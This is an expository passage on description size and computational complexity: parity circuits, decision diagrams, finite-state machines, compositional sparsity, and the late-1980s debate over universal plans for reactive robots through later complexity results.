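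Most of the simple results come from small proteins and properties such as folding and binding. *Determinants of metal import and specificity in a bacterial transporter* examines a more complicated task, the transport of manganese into a bacterial cell. The interactions were more complex than in the folding experiments, and a single rising curve could not account for them. They still had some structure, because mutations that departed from the simple model in similar ways tended to lie close together in the protein.

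## Behaviours built from intermediate results and memory

Descriptions that add up single effects and pair effects fail completely when the output depends on all the conditions jointly. The standard example is *parity*, which is 1 if an odd number of conditions hold and 0 if an even number do. A stairwell light with twenty switches works this way, because flipping any switch turns the light on or off. In the expansion that starts with every condition off, the parity of twenty conditions has a non-zero term for each of the 1,048,575 possible groups of conditions. Someone who knows the positions of nineteen switches and nothing about the twentieth has a 50% chance of guessing whether the light is on.

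A list of cases does little better. Each case sets some or all of the conditions, and the output is 1 whenever at least one case applies. Such a list is short if the cases leave many conditions unset. For parity, as Jukna explains, no case can leave any condition unset, because changing that condition would turn the output from 1 to 0 while the case still applied. Each case therefore covers a single row, and the list needs 524,288 cases, one for every row with an odd count.

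Yet 19 gates are enough. An exclusive-or (XOR) gate gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first gate combines conditions 1 and 2, the next combines that result with condition 3, and so on down the chain. The output of each gate is the parity of the conditions so far, and the later gates need no other information about them. A twenty-first condition adds one gate to the chain but 524,288 entries to the list of cases. *Boolean Circuits* arranges the gates in a tree instead, which takes the same number of gates but lets many of them work at once. With twenty conditions, no signal then passes through more than five gates.

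In the notation used earlier for the fan's circuit, the 19 gates take 16 bits each, or 304 in total. Parity has an even shorter description, because it depends only on how many conditions hold, and 21 bits can specify any behaviour of that kind. Gates can also shorten the description of a behaviour that depends on more than this count. For example, an output that is 1 when the first ten conditions and the last ten both have odd parity also takes 19 gates.

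The saving comes from computing each result once and using it wherever it is needed. We can see this by allowing only AND, OR and NOT. XOR then becomes

x XOR y = (x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y),

which mentions each input twice. In a circuit this costs little, because a wire can carry the same signal to two places, and 57 AND and OR gates (with some NOTs) compute the parity of twenty conditions. A written formula has no such wires. Jukna points out that it must work out a result again each time it uses it. If we write the chain as a formula, everything so far appears twice at each step, and by the end the formula mentions conditions 1,572,862 times.

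Repeatedly splitting the conditions into halves reduces this to 448 mentions, because each condition then goes through only four or five doublings. No formula can do much better. A theorem by Khrapchenko gives a lower limit, which is the average number of single changes that turn an output of 0 into 1, multiplied by the average number that turn a 1 into 0. Every single change flips parity, so both averages are 20 and the limit is 20 × 20 = 400.

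### Decision diagrams

In a *binary decision diagram*, the intermediate result is the current position in a network of tests. We can build a diagram for the bathroom fan by testing the light, the air and the window in that order.

1. Branch on one condition at a time. The light test leads to two tests of the air, and these lead to four tests of the window. This makes seven tests and eight endpoints, one for each row of the table.
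2. Merge identical remainders. If the light is off and the air damp, the fan runs only with the window shut. The same is true if the light is on and the air dry, so one window test can serve both cases. All the endpoints with the same output also merge, which leaves a single 0 and a single 1.
3. Drop tests that make no difference. If the light is off and the air dry, the fan stands still whatever the window does, and if the light is on and the air damp, it runs. Neither case needs a window test.

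Four tests remain: one of the light, two of the air and one of the window. To find the output for any row, we start with the light test and follow the answers to an endpoint.

Others had used such diagrams, but the computer scientist Randal Bryant gave them their standard form in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986) by requiring every path to test the conditions in the same order. He proved that for a given order, each behaviour has exactly one fully reduced diagram, which is smaller than any other diagram of that behaviour with the same order.

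The diagram for the parity of n conditions has 2n + 1 points, counting tests and endpoints, or 41 for twenty conditions. Each condition after the first appears in only two tests, because the only possible remainders are the parity of the conditions still to come and its opposite. Element distinctness, by contrast, leaves exponentially many different remainders.

The order of the tests can greatly affect how much we have to remember. Suppose a building has ten doors with two sensors each, and an alarm sounds if both sensors on any one door are triggered. If we test the sensors door by door, we only need to remember whether the first sensor on the current door was triggered, since we know the alarm sounds once we find a door with both triggered. If we test the first sensor on every door before any of the second ones, we have to remember all ten readings, because the alarm then depends on a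 different set of second sensors for each of the 1,024 possible patterns. Bryant gives the size of the diagram for any number of pairs.

| Doors | Conditions | Points, door by door | Points, all first sensors before the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | 22 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 40 | 42 | 2,097,152 |
| 30 | 60 | 62 | 2,147,483,648 |

Bryant compares a diagram to a processor that reads the conditions one by one and gives its output after the last. If the processor must store b bits about what it has read, the diagram needs at least 2^b different points to continue from. No fast method is known for finding the best order of conditions in every case, though Bryant found that people who understand a problem can usually choose a good one.

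No order works well for multiplication. Bryant proved that when two n-digit binary numbers are multiplied, at least one digit of the product needs a diagram with at least 2^(n/8) points, whatever the order. This minimum is only 256 points for 64-digit numbers, and he suspected that the true number was far higher. According to *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, a set of lecture slides, the diagrams for all the digits of a 16-digit multiplication have 40,563,945 points, and each further digit multiplies this by 2.86. At that rate, 32-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10^14 points. The complete table grows even faster, because its rows quadruple with each digit added to both numbers.

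Circuits do not have this difficulty. The long multiplication taught in school takes about 1,400 gates for two 16-digit binary numbers. It combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, whereas Bryant's diagrams test each digit only once on any path. So a behaviour that looks incompressible in one language can have a short description in another.

### Memory as reuse over time

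The diagram for parity repeats the same pair of tests for every condition after the first. If the conditions arrive one at a time, a device can reuse a single copy of these tests, provided it stores the parity so far.

A *finite-state machine* works in this way. It is always in one of S states, and at each step it receives one of k possible observations. A table gives the next state and the output for every combination of state and observation. It has S·k rows, each with log₂ S bits for the next state and b bits for the output, so it takes

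S·k·(log₂ S + b) bits,

with log₂ S rounded up if necessary. This is the machine for running parity, which gives the parity of all the observations so far after each step:

| State | Observation | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | even | 0 |
| even | 1 | odd | 1 |
| odd | 0 | odd | 1 |
| odd | 1 | even | 0 |

The last two columns take 8 bits, assuming the machine starts in the first state. These 8 bits are enough for any number of steps, while a table of histories for the same behaviour needs 2 + 4 + … + 2^20 = 2,097,150 rows for twenty steps and 4,194,302 for twenty-one. A window of recent observations of any fixed length couldn't replace the state, because the first observation affects every later output.

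A more complicated machine with 1,024 states, 16 possible observations and 8-bit outputs takes 294,912 bits, or 36 kibibytes, to describe. A table of its possible histories would have about 10^24 rows after twenty steps.

But the formula depends on the number of states, which doubles with each bit of memory. A device that repeats each yes/no observation twenty steps later has to store the last twenty observations, so it needs 2^20 states, and its table takes about 44 million bits. We can also describe the device as a row of twenty memory cells, each passing its bit to the next at every step. This shorter description is possible because a machine's table of states is itself a complete table, and any structure in it can be used to shorten it again.

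John Myhill and Anil Nerode worked out how many states a machine needs to produce a given behaviour. Two histories are equivalent if every possible continuation leads to the same later outputs after both. A machine can be in the same state after equivalent histories, but it must be in different states after histories that are not equivalent, because some continuation requires different outputs after them. The smallest number of states is therefore the number of groups of equivalent histories, as Nerode showed in *Linear automaton transformations* (1958). Giving equivalent histories the same state extends the rule for merging identical remainders in a decision diagram to runs of any length.

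For example, suppose a device reads a binary number from left to right and reports after each digit whether the number so far is divisible by 3. Adding a 0 to the end doubles the number, and adding a 1 doubles it and adds one, so only the remainder of the earlier digits after division by 3 matters. The histories fall into three groups, one for each remainder, so three states are enough, and the machine's table takes 18 bits.

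If there are infinitely many groups, no finite memory is enough. For example, a device that reports whether it has received equally many 0s and 1s must distinguish five 1s from six, because five more 0s make the numbers equal only in the first case. The same is true of any two different numbers of 1s, so each number needs its own state, and the device can receive any number of 1s.

For a run of at most twenty steps, 41 states are enough, one for each possible difference between the two counts. The theorem rules out a fixed amount of memory for runs of any length, but a program of a few lines can still describe the behaviour if it has a counter that can grow. After T steps, the counter takes only about log₂ T bits.

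### Why natural behaviours might have this form

Shannon's bound on circuits implies that most unrestricted behaviours need about 2^n/n gates, however much they reuse intermediate results. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) looked to physics for a reason why the behaviours that people and machines deal with might be so much simpler.

A complete table for telling cats from dogs in greyscale pictures with a million pixels and 256 shades would have 256^1,000,000 rows, a number with about 2.4 million digits. *Neural networks* consist of many simple units that each apply a fixed curve to a weighted sum of their inputs. They do such tasks well with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers.

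Lin and colleagues begin with how the pictures arise. Let p(x|y) be the probability of picture x when it shows animal y. Bayes' theorem turns this into the probability of each animal given the picture:

p(y|x) = p(x|y)·p(y) / Σ p(x|y′)·p(y′),

where the sum runs over all the animals y′. If p(x|y) has a short description, so does the rule for recognising animals. Lin and colleagues then write −ln p(x|y) as a sum of terms for single variables, pairs and larger groups, like the expansions for proteins. In physics this quantity corresponds to energy, and they give several reasons why it often has few independent terms.

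Physical systems allow short descriptions partly because physical laws are of low order. The energy formulas of physics, including those of the standard model of particle physics, usually multiply at most two to four variables together. For n variables, the number of terms then grows at most as n^4 instead of exponentially. The laws are also local, meaning that things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, so nearly all the terms that link distant variables are zero. Finally, the laws are the same at different places and times, and this symmetry gives many of the remaining terms the same value.

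Each of these restrictions shortens the description for a microphone that records air pressure at a thousand successive moments. If no term involves more than two readings, there are 501,501 terms. If only neighbouring readings interact, a few thousand remain. If the same rule also holds at every moment, three numbers are enough.

Lin and colleagues also argue that complex things usually arise through a series of simple steps. In cosmology, about ten numbers determine the statistics of the early universe's density. Those statistics lead to the pattern of background radiation, then to maps of the sky, and finally to a telescope's raw data, which for the Planck satellite amounted to around 10^12 numbers. Each step has a short description, so the whole process does too.

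Recognition can go through the same steps in reverse. Lin and colleagues prove that an ideal observer can work back one level at a time, keeping only what bears on the previous level, and lose no information about the original cause beyond what the forward steps already lost. They prove that a function exists for each backward step, but not that it is easy to compute. Some steps are easy to carry out but apparently very hard to undo, and cryptography relies on them. For natural images, Lin and colleagues argue only that small networks could plausibly compute the backward steps.

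Lin and colleagues also show how many more units a network can need when it can't use intermediate results. Four units can multiply two numbers as accurately as we like. A network can multiply 32 numbers by multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the products in pairs, until one number is left. This takes 31 multiplications and 124 units in five stages. In a network with a single layer of units between input and output, no unit can use another's result. Lin and colleagues prove that such a network needs 2^32 units, about 4.3 billion, if each unit's output varies smoothly with its input. But if the 32 numbers can only be 0 or 1, one unit is enough, because it only has to detect whether they add up to 32.

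The argument from physics covers only some cases. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that even data from a very simple law usually become complicated if we leave out some variables or observe only an arbitrary transformation of them. A camera does both, since it records light from the surfaces facing it and nothing behind them. Lin and colleagues say only that drawings, text and music probably resemble the natural data that inspired them more than they resemble random data.

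### Parts with few inputs

Tomaso Poggio, who studies the theory of learning at MIT, and his colleagues give a more general explanation that doesn't depend on particular physical laws. They call a behaviour *compositionally sparse* if we can build it from parts that each have only a few inputs, and if the number of parts grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of conditions. A chain of XOR gates is an example.

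For measured inputs, the saving can be huge. With twenty gauges and an acceptable error of one per cent, a grid needs about 10^40 cells if all that is known about the behaviour is a limit on its slope. If the behaviour instead combines the readings in pairs, then combines the results, and so on, it consists of 19 parts with two inputs each. Each part needs a grid of about 10^4 cells, so all 19 need about 190,000.

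This leaves out how errors build up from one part to the next. If no part magnifies the errors in its inputs, the total error after five levels is at most five times the error of one part. To keep the total error within 1 per cent, each part then has to be accurate to 0.2 per cent, which raises the total number of cells to about 4.75 million. If the parts do magnify errors, the total error can grow exponentially with the number of levels.

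In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of result to networks with more adjustable numbers than training examples. They limited the overall size of those numbers rather than how many there are. The guaranteed accuracy depends on the smoothness of the most demanding part and its number of inputs, not on the number of inputs to the whole function. Very rough parts reduce the benefit because the smoothness values of successive levels multiply. For example, three levels that each have a smoothness of one half are as hard as one level with a smoothness of one eighth.

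An intermediate result saves even more space when several outputs share it. Suppose a device stores ten facts about the home state of each of 10,000 American towns, such as the state's capital, and each fact takes six bits. A table that lists all ten facts for every town takes 600,000 bits. If the device instead looks up the town's state and then the facts about that state, it needs 60,000 bits for the towns and 3,000 for the facts about the fifty states.

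There is some evidence that language models use intermediate results. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found internal activity corresponding to "Texas" on the way to the answer "Austin". This is one question with an obvious intermediate step, so we can learn little from it about how much of the model's behaviour works the same way.

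*Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions* (Poggio and Fraser, 2024) makes the most general claim, arguing that every efficiently computable behaviour is compositionally sparse. "Efficiently" here means in a time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), which lists the language model GPT-5 as a co-author, gives a short proof.

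The proof uses a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. We draw the whole tape once for every step of the computation. A cell's contents after a step depend only on what that cell and its immediate neighbours contained just before, and on whether the machine was at one of these cells and in which state. Each cell in the drawing is therefore a small part with few inputs. A computation of T steps reaches at most about T cells, so the drawing has about T² parts. If T is at most a fixed power of the input length, so is the number of parts. We can replace each part with a few gates of at most three inputs, or with a few units of a neural network.

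### How much this explains

This theorem's generality is also the main objection to using it as an explanation. Danhofer and colleagues, who prove it too, call the property "not very restrictive". If every behaviour a computer can carry out in reasonable time has this property, it can't explain why recognising a cat is easier to learn than another of these behaviours.

A modern cipher with a 128-bit key takes a few kilobytes to describe and runs quickly, so it consists of simple parts, but its outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. Danhofer and colleagues note that Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proved in 1986 that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, no efficient method can learn from examples every behaviour that a small circuit can compute. Danhofer and colleagues conclude that compositional sparsity is necessary for an efficient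 description but not sufficient for efficient learning.

The property means almost nothing for a single device. Every behaviour, even an incompressible one, has a circuit made of two-input gates. The definition excludes incompressible behaviours only by limiting how fast the number of parts may grow with n. That limit applies to a rule that covers every n, and any single table with twenty conditions satisfies it if the fixed power is large enough. In practice, the number of parts is what matters.

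Efficiently computable behaviours are, however, extremely rare among all possible behaviours. With a thousand conditions, a circuit of a million gates takes about 44 million bits to describe, while a typical behaviour takes about 2^1000 bits. The theorem therefore explains why a behaviour that some process carries out quickly has a far shorter description than its table. It assumes that such a process exists, and the arguments of Lin and colleagues about locality and simple steps are reasons to expect one in nature. Neither the theorem nor those arguments show which behaviours a learner can find.

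*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) takes Lin and colleagues to show that the functions we care about are a tiny fraction of all functions, but argues that the more interesting question is how networks find the ones that work. Lin and colleagues deliberately left that question aside. *deep learning as program synthesis* proposes that training amounts to a search for simple algorithms, built from smaller ones, that explain the data. The essay presents this answer as a hypothesis that still needs a formal statement.

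Danhofer and colleagues discuss two narrower hypotheses that would explain more if they were true. According to the *manifold hypothesis*, the inputs that occur lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the number of measurements, so most rows of the table never matter. In a *multi-index model*, the output depends only on a few weighted sums of the inputs. A cipher that treats all its input bits alike satisfies neither hypothesis, so the two hypotheses separate some easily computed behaviours from others. But real data often depart from the smooth surface that the manifold hypothesis assumes, and no known method can reliably find the map from the measurements to the surface. Most results about learning multi-index models concern networks with two or three layers and simplified training methods. Even a seemingly minor assumption, such as using each example only once, can greatly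 change the number of examples required in theory.

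## The dispute over agents that carry a complete table of actions

In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued about whether the exponential size of complete tables made a proposed robot design impractical. Planning programs at the time usually worked out a sequence of actions leading from a known starting point to a goal. If something unexpected happened on the way, the rest of the sequence could be useless. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed instead giving the robot a *universal plan*, which specifies what to do next in every situation the robot could be in. The robot senses its situation, takes the action the plan gives, and senses again.

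Schoppers's standard example is a robot that has to build a tower of three blocks, A on B on C, while a baby plays at the same table. His later patent, *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method*, describes a version in which the baby can knock down towers, snatch blocks from the robot's hand and throw them at the robot. The robot may not touch the baby or keep anything out of the baby's reach.

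A program can derive a universal plan from general rules about what each action does. To put block A on block B, it finds that lowering the arm will work if B is clear, the hand is holding A and the hand is over B. It then treats each of these conditions as a goal and looks for actions that achieve it, building a tree of goals and actions. A branch ends when the conditions for its last action must already hold, given that all the goals above it are unmet. Further rules determine the order of the actions. For example, B has to go onto C before A goes onto B, because the arm can lift only one block at a time.

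To choose an action, the robot follows the tree down from the goal until it reaches an action whose conditions all hold. If the baby knocks the tower over, the same tree leads it to a different action. The tree therefore describes a complete table. The dispute was about how long such a description has to be.

### Ginsberg's count

Ginsberg replied with the counting argument in *Universal Planning* (1989). He considered a robot with *n* yes/no sensors and *a* devices that it can switch on or off. He assumed that the sensors are independent, so every combination of readings is a possible situation, and that the readings are always enough to determine what the robot should do.

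If an agent has n binary inputs and controls a devices that are each on or off, there are 2^n situations and 2^a ways to set the devices in each, which makes (2^a)^(2^n) universal plans. At most 16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits have g gates. Ginsberg concludes from these two counts that a typical plan needs on the order of 2^n gates.

For a single device, this is somewhat too high. With thirty sensors, his two counts are equal at about 20 million gates, while 2^30 is over a billion. Correcting for circuits that he counted more than once raises the 20 million to Shannon's figure of about 2^n/n, or 36 million. Shannon's figure reaches a billion at about 35 sensors, whereas 2^n reaches it at 30. The difference disappears if the robot has as many devices as sensors, because a outputs need about a·2^n/n gates, which equals 2^n when a = n.

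Ginsberg argued that it hardly helps to let a robot act approximately, such as by moving 1.5 inches where 1.6 would be best, because even a robot that decides only whether to act needs a one-bit answer in each of the 2^n situations. The table would also still grow exponentially if a fixed share of its actions could be wrong, as other tables do when some of their rows can be wrong.

Ginsberg accepted that some plans have short descriptions. In an extreme case, a sensor could report "take action 1 now". He doubted that the plans robots need had short descriptions, and gave the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9!, or 362,880, possible arrangements, and the plan needs an action for each.

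This example doesn't satisfy his assumption of independent sensors. Suppose the robot has a sensor for each statement of the form "block x is on block y". Nine blocks need 72 such sensors, which have 2^72, or about 5 × 10^21, combinations of readings. But nine blocks can form only 4,596,553 different sets of stacks, so only about one combination in 10^15 can occur.

A short rule also solves the problem. If the tower contains a wrong block, or another block is on top of the next one needed, the robot moves the top block of that pile to the table. Otherwise it puts the next block on the tower. Each block moves at most twice, so the robot finishes in 18 moves or fewer, although a shorter solution may exist.

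Ginsberg's other examples are harder to dismiss. In chess, moving one piece by a square can change the best move completely. In the baby example, a person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice could depend on where the baby is and whose baby it is. Even an output that depends on every condition can have a short rule, as parity does, so neither example proves that a long description is necessary. But nobody had shown that these problems have enough structure for a short plan, and Ginsberg thought it was up to Schoppers to show that they do.

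The counting argument also creates a difficulty for Ginsberg's own recommendation that a robot should look, think and only then act, because a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates. He replied that people can solve planning problems by figuring out what to do, and that a machine could presumably imitate them, as long as the world is reasonably predictable.

### Chapman's block-stacking program

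In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) pointed out that a predictable world helps universal plans just as much. The same counting argument would imply that vision needs a number of gates exponential in the number of pixels. Vision needs fewer because most combinations of pixels never occur, and a visual system can sort the rest into categories with fairly little computation.

The count also assumes that the robot's action depends only on its current sensor readings. Pengi, a program Chapman and Philip Agre had written to play a video game, keeps some information from one moment to the next, so it can respond differently to identical readings, although Ginsberg had classed it as an approximate universal plan. Chapman cites a result by John Tsotsos that a small amount of memory can reduce the circuitry for vision from exponential in the number of pixels to proportional to it.

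To show how this works, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that solves a more general version of the fruitcake problem. It copies any stack of blocks it is given as a model. A central circuit of 152 gates controls a visual system through *markers*, which are pointers to places in the scene. The circuit can make the visual system put a marker on a block with a given letter or move a marker in some direction. The visual system reports what is at each marker and whether two markers are in the same place.

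Blockhead copies a stack in four steps:

1. Put a marker on any block, move it down to the block resting on the table, then move it right until there is nothing further in that direction. It is now at the bottom of the rightmost stack, which is the one to copy.
2. Put a second marker on a block with the same letter, for use in the new stack.
3. Move a third marker from there to the top of the pile. If the second and third markers are in different places, move the top block to the table and repeat this step.
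4. Put the uncovered block on the new stack and move the first marker up by one block. If it is now in empty space, the copy is complete. Otherwise return to step 2.

Chapman's demonstration uses 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45!, or about 10^56, ways, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them. The circuit is small because it uses almost none of the information in the scene. For example, it clears a block the same way whichever blocks are on top. Blockhead's five markers also serve as memory, and on a 45-by-45 grid they can store about 55 bits. The circuit needs no table of the 2^55 possible states because it treats all positions alike.

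The figure of 152 gates excludes the visual system, which does most of the computation. Chapman acknowledges that the visual system was supposed to start from pixels but read the blocks' positions and letters directly from the simulation's data. The central circuit could not process the whole scene at once, because distinguishing 45! arrangements takes 187 bits and no output of a circuit with 152 two-input gates can depend on more than 153 bits.

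Ginsberg had already objected to hiding computation in the sensors. Nils Nilsson had built a universal plan for "fruitcake", but its sensors reported how much of the word was complete and which block to move first to clear another. The objection applies less to Blockhead, because its visual operations are general, apart from reading letters.

Including the missing gates would not make the growth exponential either. Finding a given letter means comparing a five-bit code at each position and then picking one match. This takes about 11 gates per position, or about 22,000 for the whole grid. Recognising letters from pixels would take more gates, but their number would still grow in proportion to the size of the picture.

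Blockhead shows that the fruitcake problem was a poor example, but it can't show that harder problems have small solutions. Chapman calls Blockhead a trivial system, written in a day to solve a trivial problem. He also concedes that Pengi works only in its own game, doesn't improve with practice and can't handle some kinds of new situations.

### Plans with variables

In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), Schoppers also rejected the assumption that sensors are independent. He found that if only w situations are possible, a typical plan should grow as w/log w. This agrees with Jukna's result for circuits when only some rows matter, and it becomes 2^n/n when all 2^n combinations are possible.

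The correction alone is not enough, because the number of possible situations can itself grow very quickly. Schoppers puts it at about N^N for N blocks, yet his universal plans for stacking them grow only as N³. The table below uses exact counts of the possible sets of stacks and omits constant factors in the last two columns.

| Blocks | Possible sets of stacks, w | w/log₂ w | N³ |
|---|---|---|---|
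| 3 | 13 | 4 | 27 |
| 6 | 4,051 | 338 | 216 |
| 9 | 4,596,553 | about 208,000 | 729 |
| 12 | about 12.5 billion | about 372 million | 1,728 |

Schoppers attributes the difference to variables. The rule "to clear block x, remove whatever block is on it" covers every pair of blocks, while a plan without variables needs a separate branch for each block that might be on top.

Suppose that each action has p conditions, and that v of these introduce a variable that any of b objects could fill. Without variables, each action leads to p + (b − 1)·v branches instead of p. If there are three conditions and one of them could involve any of nine blocks, that makes 11 branches instead of 3. After five levels, the tree has 11^5 = 161,051 branches without variables and 3^5 = 243 with them. Schoppers expresses the saving in a general formula, which gives the expected size of a plan with variables as

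(w/log w)^(1/log_p(p + (b − 1)·v)).

In the example the exponent is about 0.46. If no condition introduces a variable, it is 1 and there is no saving.

This is good evidence that a universal plan can be short in a world where the same rule applies to many objects. It doesn't answer Ginsberg's point about chess, where the best move may depend on exactly which piece is on which square.

### Storing answers to save time

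A robot with general rules about its actions can often find an action without a prepared plan by searching through the rules. But Schoppers (1989) explains in *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* that the action it finds might come too late or be seriously wrong. His planner does the search beforehand and adds the results to the rules.

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) compares a universal plan to a *cache*, a store of answers that saves working them out again. A larger cache takes more space but reduces the average time needed to choose an action. Schoppers thought it undesirable to store every answer or to work out every answer on the spot, but he argued for more storage than Ginsberg wanted.

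Ginsberg doubted that finding a stored answer quickly was very important. He cited Schoppers's result that arranging the stored plans as a decision tree reduces the time to find the right one by about 30 per cent. Ginsberg thought the main problem probably lay in situations for which the robot has no plan.

Suppose that looking up an action takes a thousandth of a second and planning takes ten seconds. If the store covers 99 per cent of situations, an average decision takes about 0.1 seconds, nearly all of it from planning in the remaining 1 per cent. Making the look-up 30 per cent faster would barely change the average. Without the store, every decision would take ten seconds, during which the baby might move the blocks again.

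*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguishes *pure* reactive plans, which specify an action for every situation, from *caching* plans, which cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg thought his critics accepted this distinction. His original article had already conceded that an agent could prepare for all the reasonably likely situations, and even the vaguely likely ones. For the rest, it could store "plan" as the action, as Nilsson suggested.

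This narrowed the dispute to pure plans, and to whether the ones that solve actual planning problems are as large as most.

### Small, fast and complete plans

In 1996, Jonsson and Bäckström made this question precise in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*. In their planning problems, a situation is a list of facts, each true or false, and each action has conditions and effects. They call a universal plan *complete* if following it leads to the goal from every situation where the goal is reachable. The plan is small if its description and working memory grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description, and fast if the time to choose each action is limited in the same way.

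A complete plan is easy to construct if it doesn't have to be both small and fast. A fast plan can be a decision tree that stores the first action of a shortest solution for every situation. Finding an action takes at most one test per fact, but the tree is exponentially large. A small plan can be a program that searches for a shortest solution, gives its first action and searches again after the robot has acted. This program needs little memory but may take exponentially long.

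Each solution has to be as short as possible. Suppose a robot has to switch on a lamp, and its planner always begins with a needless step, either opening a shut door or shutting an open one. Either plan would work if the robot carried it out in full, but a robot that plans again after every action would open and shut the door forever.

Jonsson and Bäckström then proved that some planning problems almost certainly have no plan that is small, fast and complete. They turn 3-SAT into a planning problem:

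1. For n variables, there are at most 8n³ possible clauses. The problem has a fact for each clause, which means "this clause is dealt with", and two facts for each variable, which mean "set to true" and "set to false".
2. One kind of action sets a variable that has no value yet. Another marks a clause as dealt with if one of its variables has a suitable value.
3. The goal is to have every clause marked. At the start, all the clauses that are not in the formula are already marked, so the robot can reach the goal exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

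All formulas with n variables share the same actions and goal and differ only in the starting situation, so a single universal plan must handle all of them. For ten variables, a solution takes at most 8,020 actions. If the plan were small and fast, we could follow it from any starting situation and soon find out whether the formula is satisfiable.

NP problems would then have circuits whose size is bounded by a fixed power of the input length. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2012) cites a theorem by Richard Karp and Richard Lipton that this would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes that starts with P and NP and allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for every" at each level. It collapses if some level already contains all the later ones.

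Most researchers believe that the hierarchy doesn't collapse, but nobody has proved it. The assumption stands after the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026, because the new algorithm for 3-SAT still takes more than polynomial time. The algorithm does make the planning problems in this proof somewhat easier, because turning it into a circuit gives a universal plan whose size grows less than exponentially with the number of variables.

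The theorem supports Ginsberg's general claim without assuming that sensors are independent. Jonsson and Bäckström add that it still holds for Schoppers's plans, which use variables, because it applies to any small and fast mechanism. That includes planning programs, so the theorem also limits Ginsberg's alternative of thinking before acting, which works for such problems only if the robot can sometimes think for a very long time.

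For the blocks world, the answer depends on whether the solution has to be as short as possible. The simple fruitcake rule is small, fast and complete, which supports Chapman and Schoppers. Gupta and Nau (1991), in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning*, showed that finding a shortest solution is NP-hard. According to Jonsson and Bäckström, Bart Selman proved in 1994 that, unless NP has circuits of polynomial size, there is a blocks-world goal for which no small, fast universal plan always gives a shortest solution. This supports Ginsberg, but only when the robot must always use the fewest possible moves.

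A plan can be very simple if the robot is allowed far more moves. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, studied problems in which the robot can undo every action, as it can when stacking blocks. In such problems, a robot that moves at random will eventually reach the goal if it is reachable. The plan needs only a counter to determine when to give up, and each choice takes very little time. But the number of moves can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. For a problem with twenty facts and forty actions, the bound on the expected number is about 4 × 10^13. They also compared a planner based on this idea with a conventional planner, and neither was consistently faster.

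A universal plan can also be much shorter than a conventional one. Bäckström and Jonsson describe a binary counter as a planning problem. Each action turns one bit from 0 to 1 and resets the lower bits to 0, and is possible only when all the lower bits are 1. Counting from zero to the highest thirty-bit number takes over a billion actions, and a conventional plan lists them all. The universal plan needs only thirty rules, one for each action. This supports Schoppers's claim that one universal plan can compactly represent many conventional plans, but Bäckström and Jonsson also prove that long plans can't always be compressed in a useful way.

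### Exactly optimal policies

Liberatore (2002), in *The Size of MDP Factored Policies*, extended the question to actions with uncertain results. In a *Markov decision process*, each action leads to various situations with given probabilities, and situations carry rewards. In *factored* form, yes/no variables describe the situation and circuits calculate the probabilities and rewards, so the description can be short even though the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of variables. A *policy* gives the action for each situation, and an optimal policy earns the highest average reward.

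An optimal policy can be hard to find even when it has a short description. Liberatore compares this to deciding whether a computer program ever stops, which no general method can do, although the answer is a single bit. To show that the description can also be long, he constructs a process that again encodes 3-SAT.

With ten variables, the process first makes 24,000 random draws, which produce a formula with 8,000 clauses. The agent then chooses between a safe action, which earns 1, and a gamble. The gamble sets the ten variables at random and earns 2,048 if they satisfy the formula and nothing otherwise. There are 1,024 ways to set the variables, so each one that satisfies the formula adds 2 to the gamble's average earnings. The gamble is therefore the better choice exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

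If every such process had an optimal policy with a circuit of polynomial size, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Liberatore writes in the abstract that some optimal policies require exponential space, but the proof rules out only polynomial size. We have known since October 2026 that circuits of less than exponential size are enough for this process.

Liberatore concludes that an agent can either work out each action when it is needed or accept a policy that is not quite optimal. In his own example, a slightly worse policy does almost as well as an optimal one. A given setting of the variables satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies all 8,000 clauses with probability about 10^−464. Satisfiable formulas are so rare that an agent that always takes the safe action loses less than 10^−460 on average. The example requires a large circuit only because an optimal policy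 has to choose correctly even in situations that almost never arise.

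## Learning and checking a behaviour without going through every row

Schoppers's robot began with rules about what each of its actions does, and a planner worked out the rest. Often nobody has such rules. A learner has to infer a behaviour, and an inspector has to judge a finished device, from only some of the rows in its table. If the behaviour is unrestricted, they can't infer anything about the other rows from the ones they have seen.

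The observed rows don't determine the output in an unseen row, even when only one row is missing. Two of the bathroom fan's 256 possible behaviours fit any observations of seven different rows, and one gives a 1 in the eighth row while the other gives a 0. In general, with n binary inputs, 2^(2^n − r) behaviours remain possible after r different rows have been observed. Exactly half of them give a 1 in any given unseen row, because each behaviour can be paired with another that differs only in that row.

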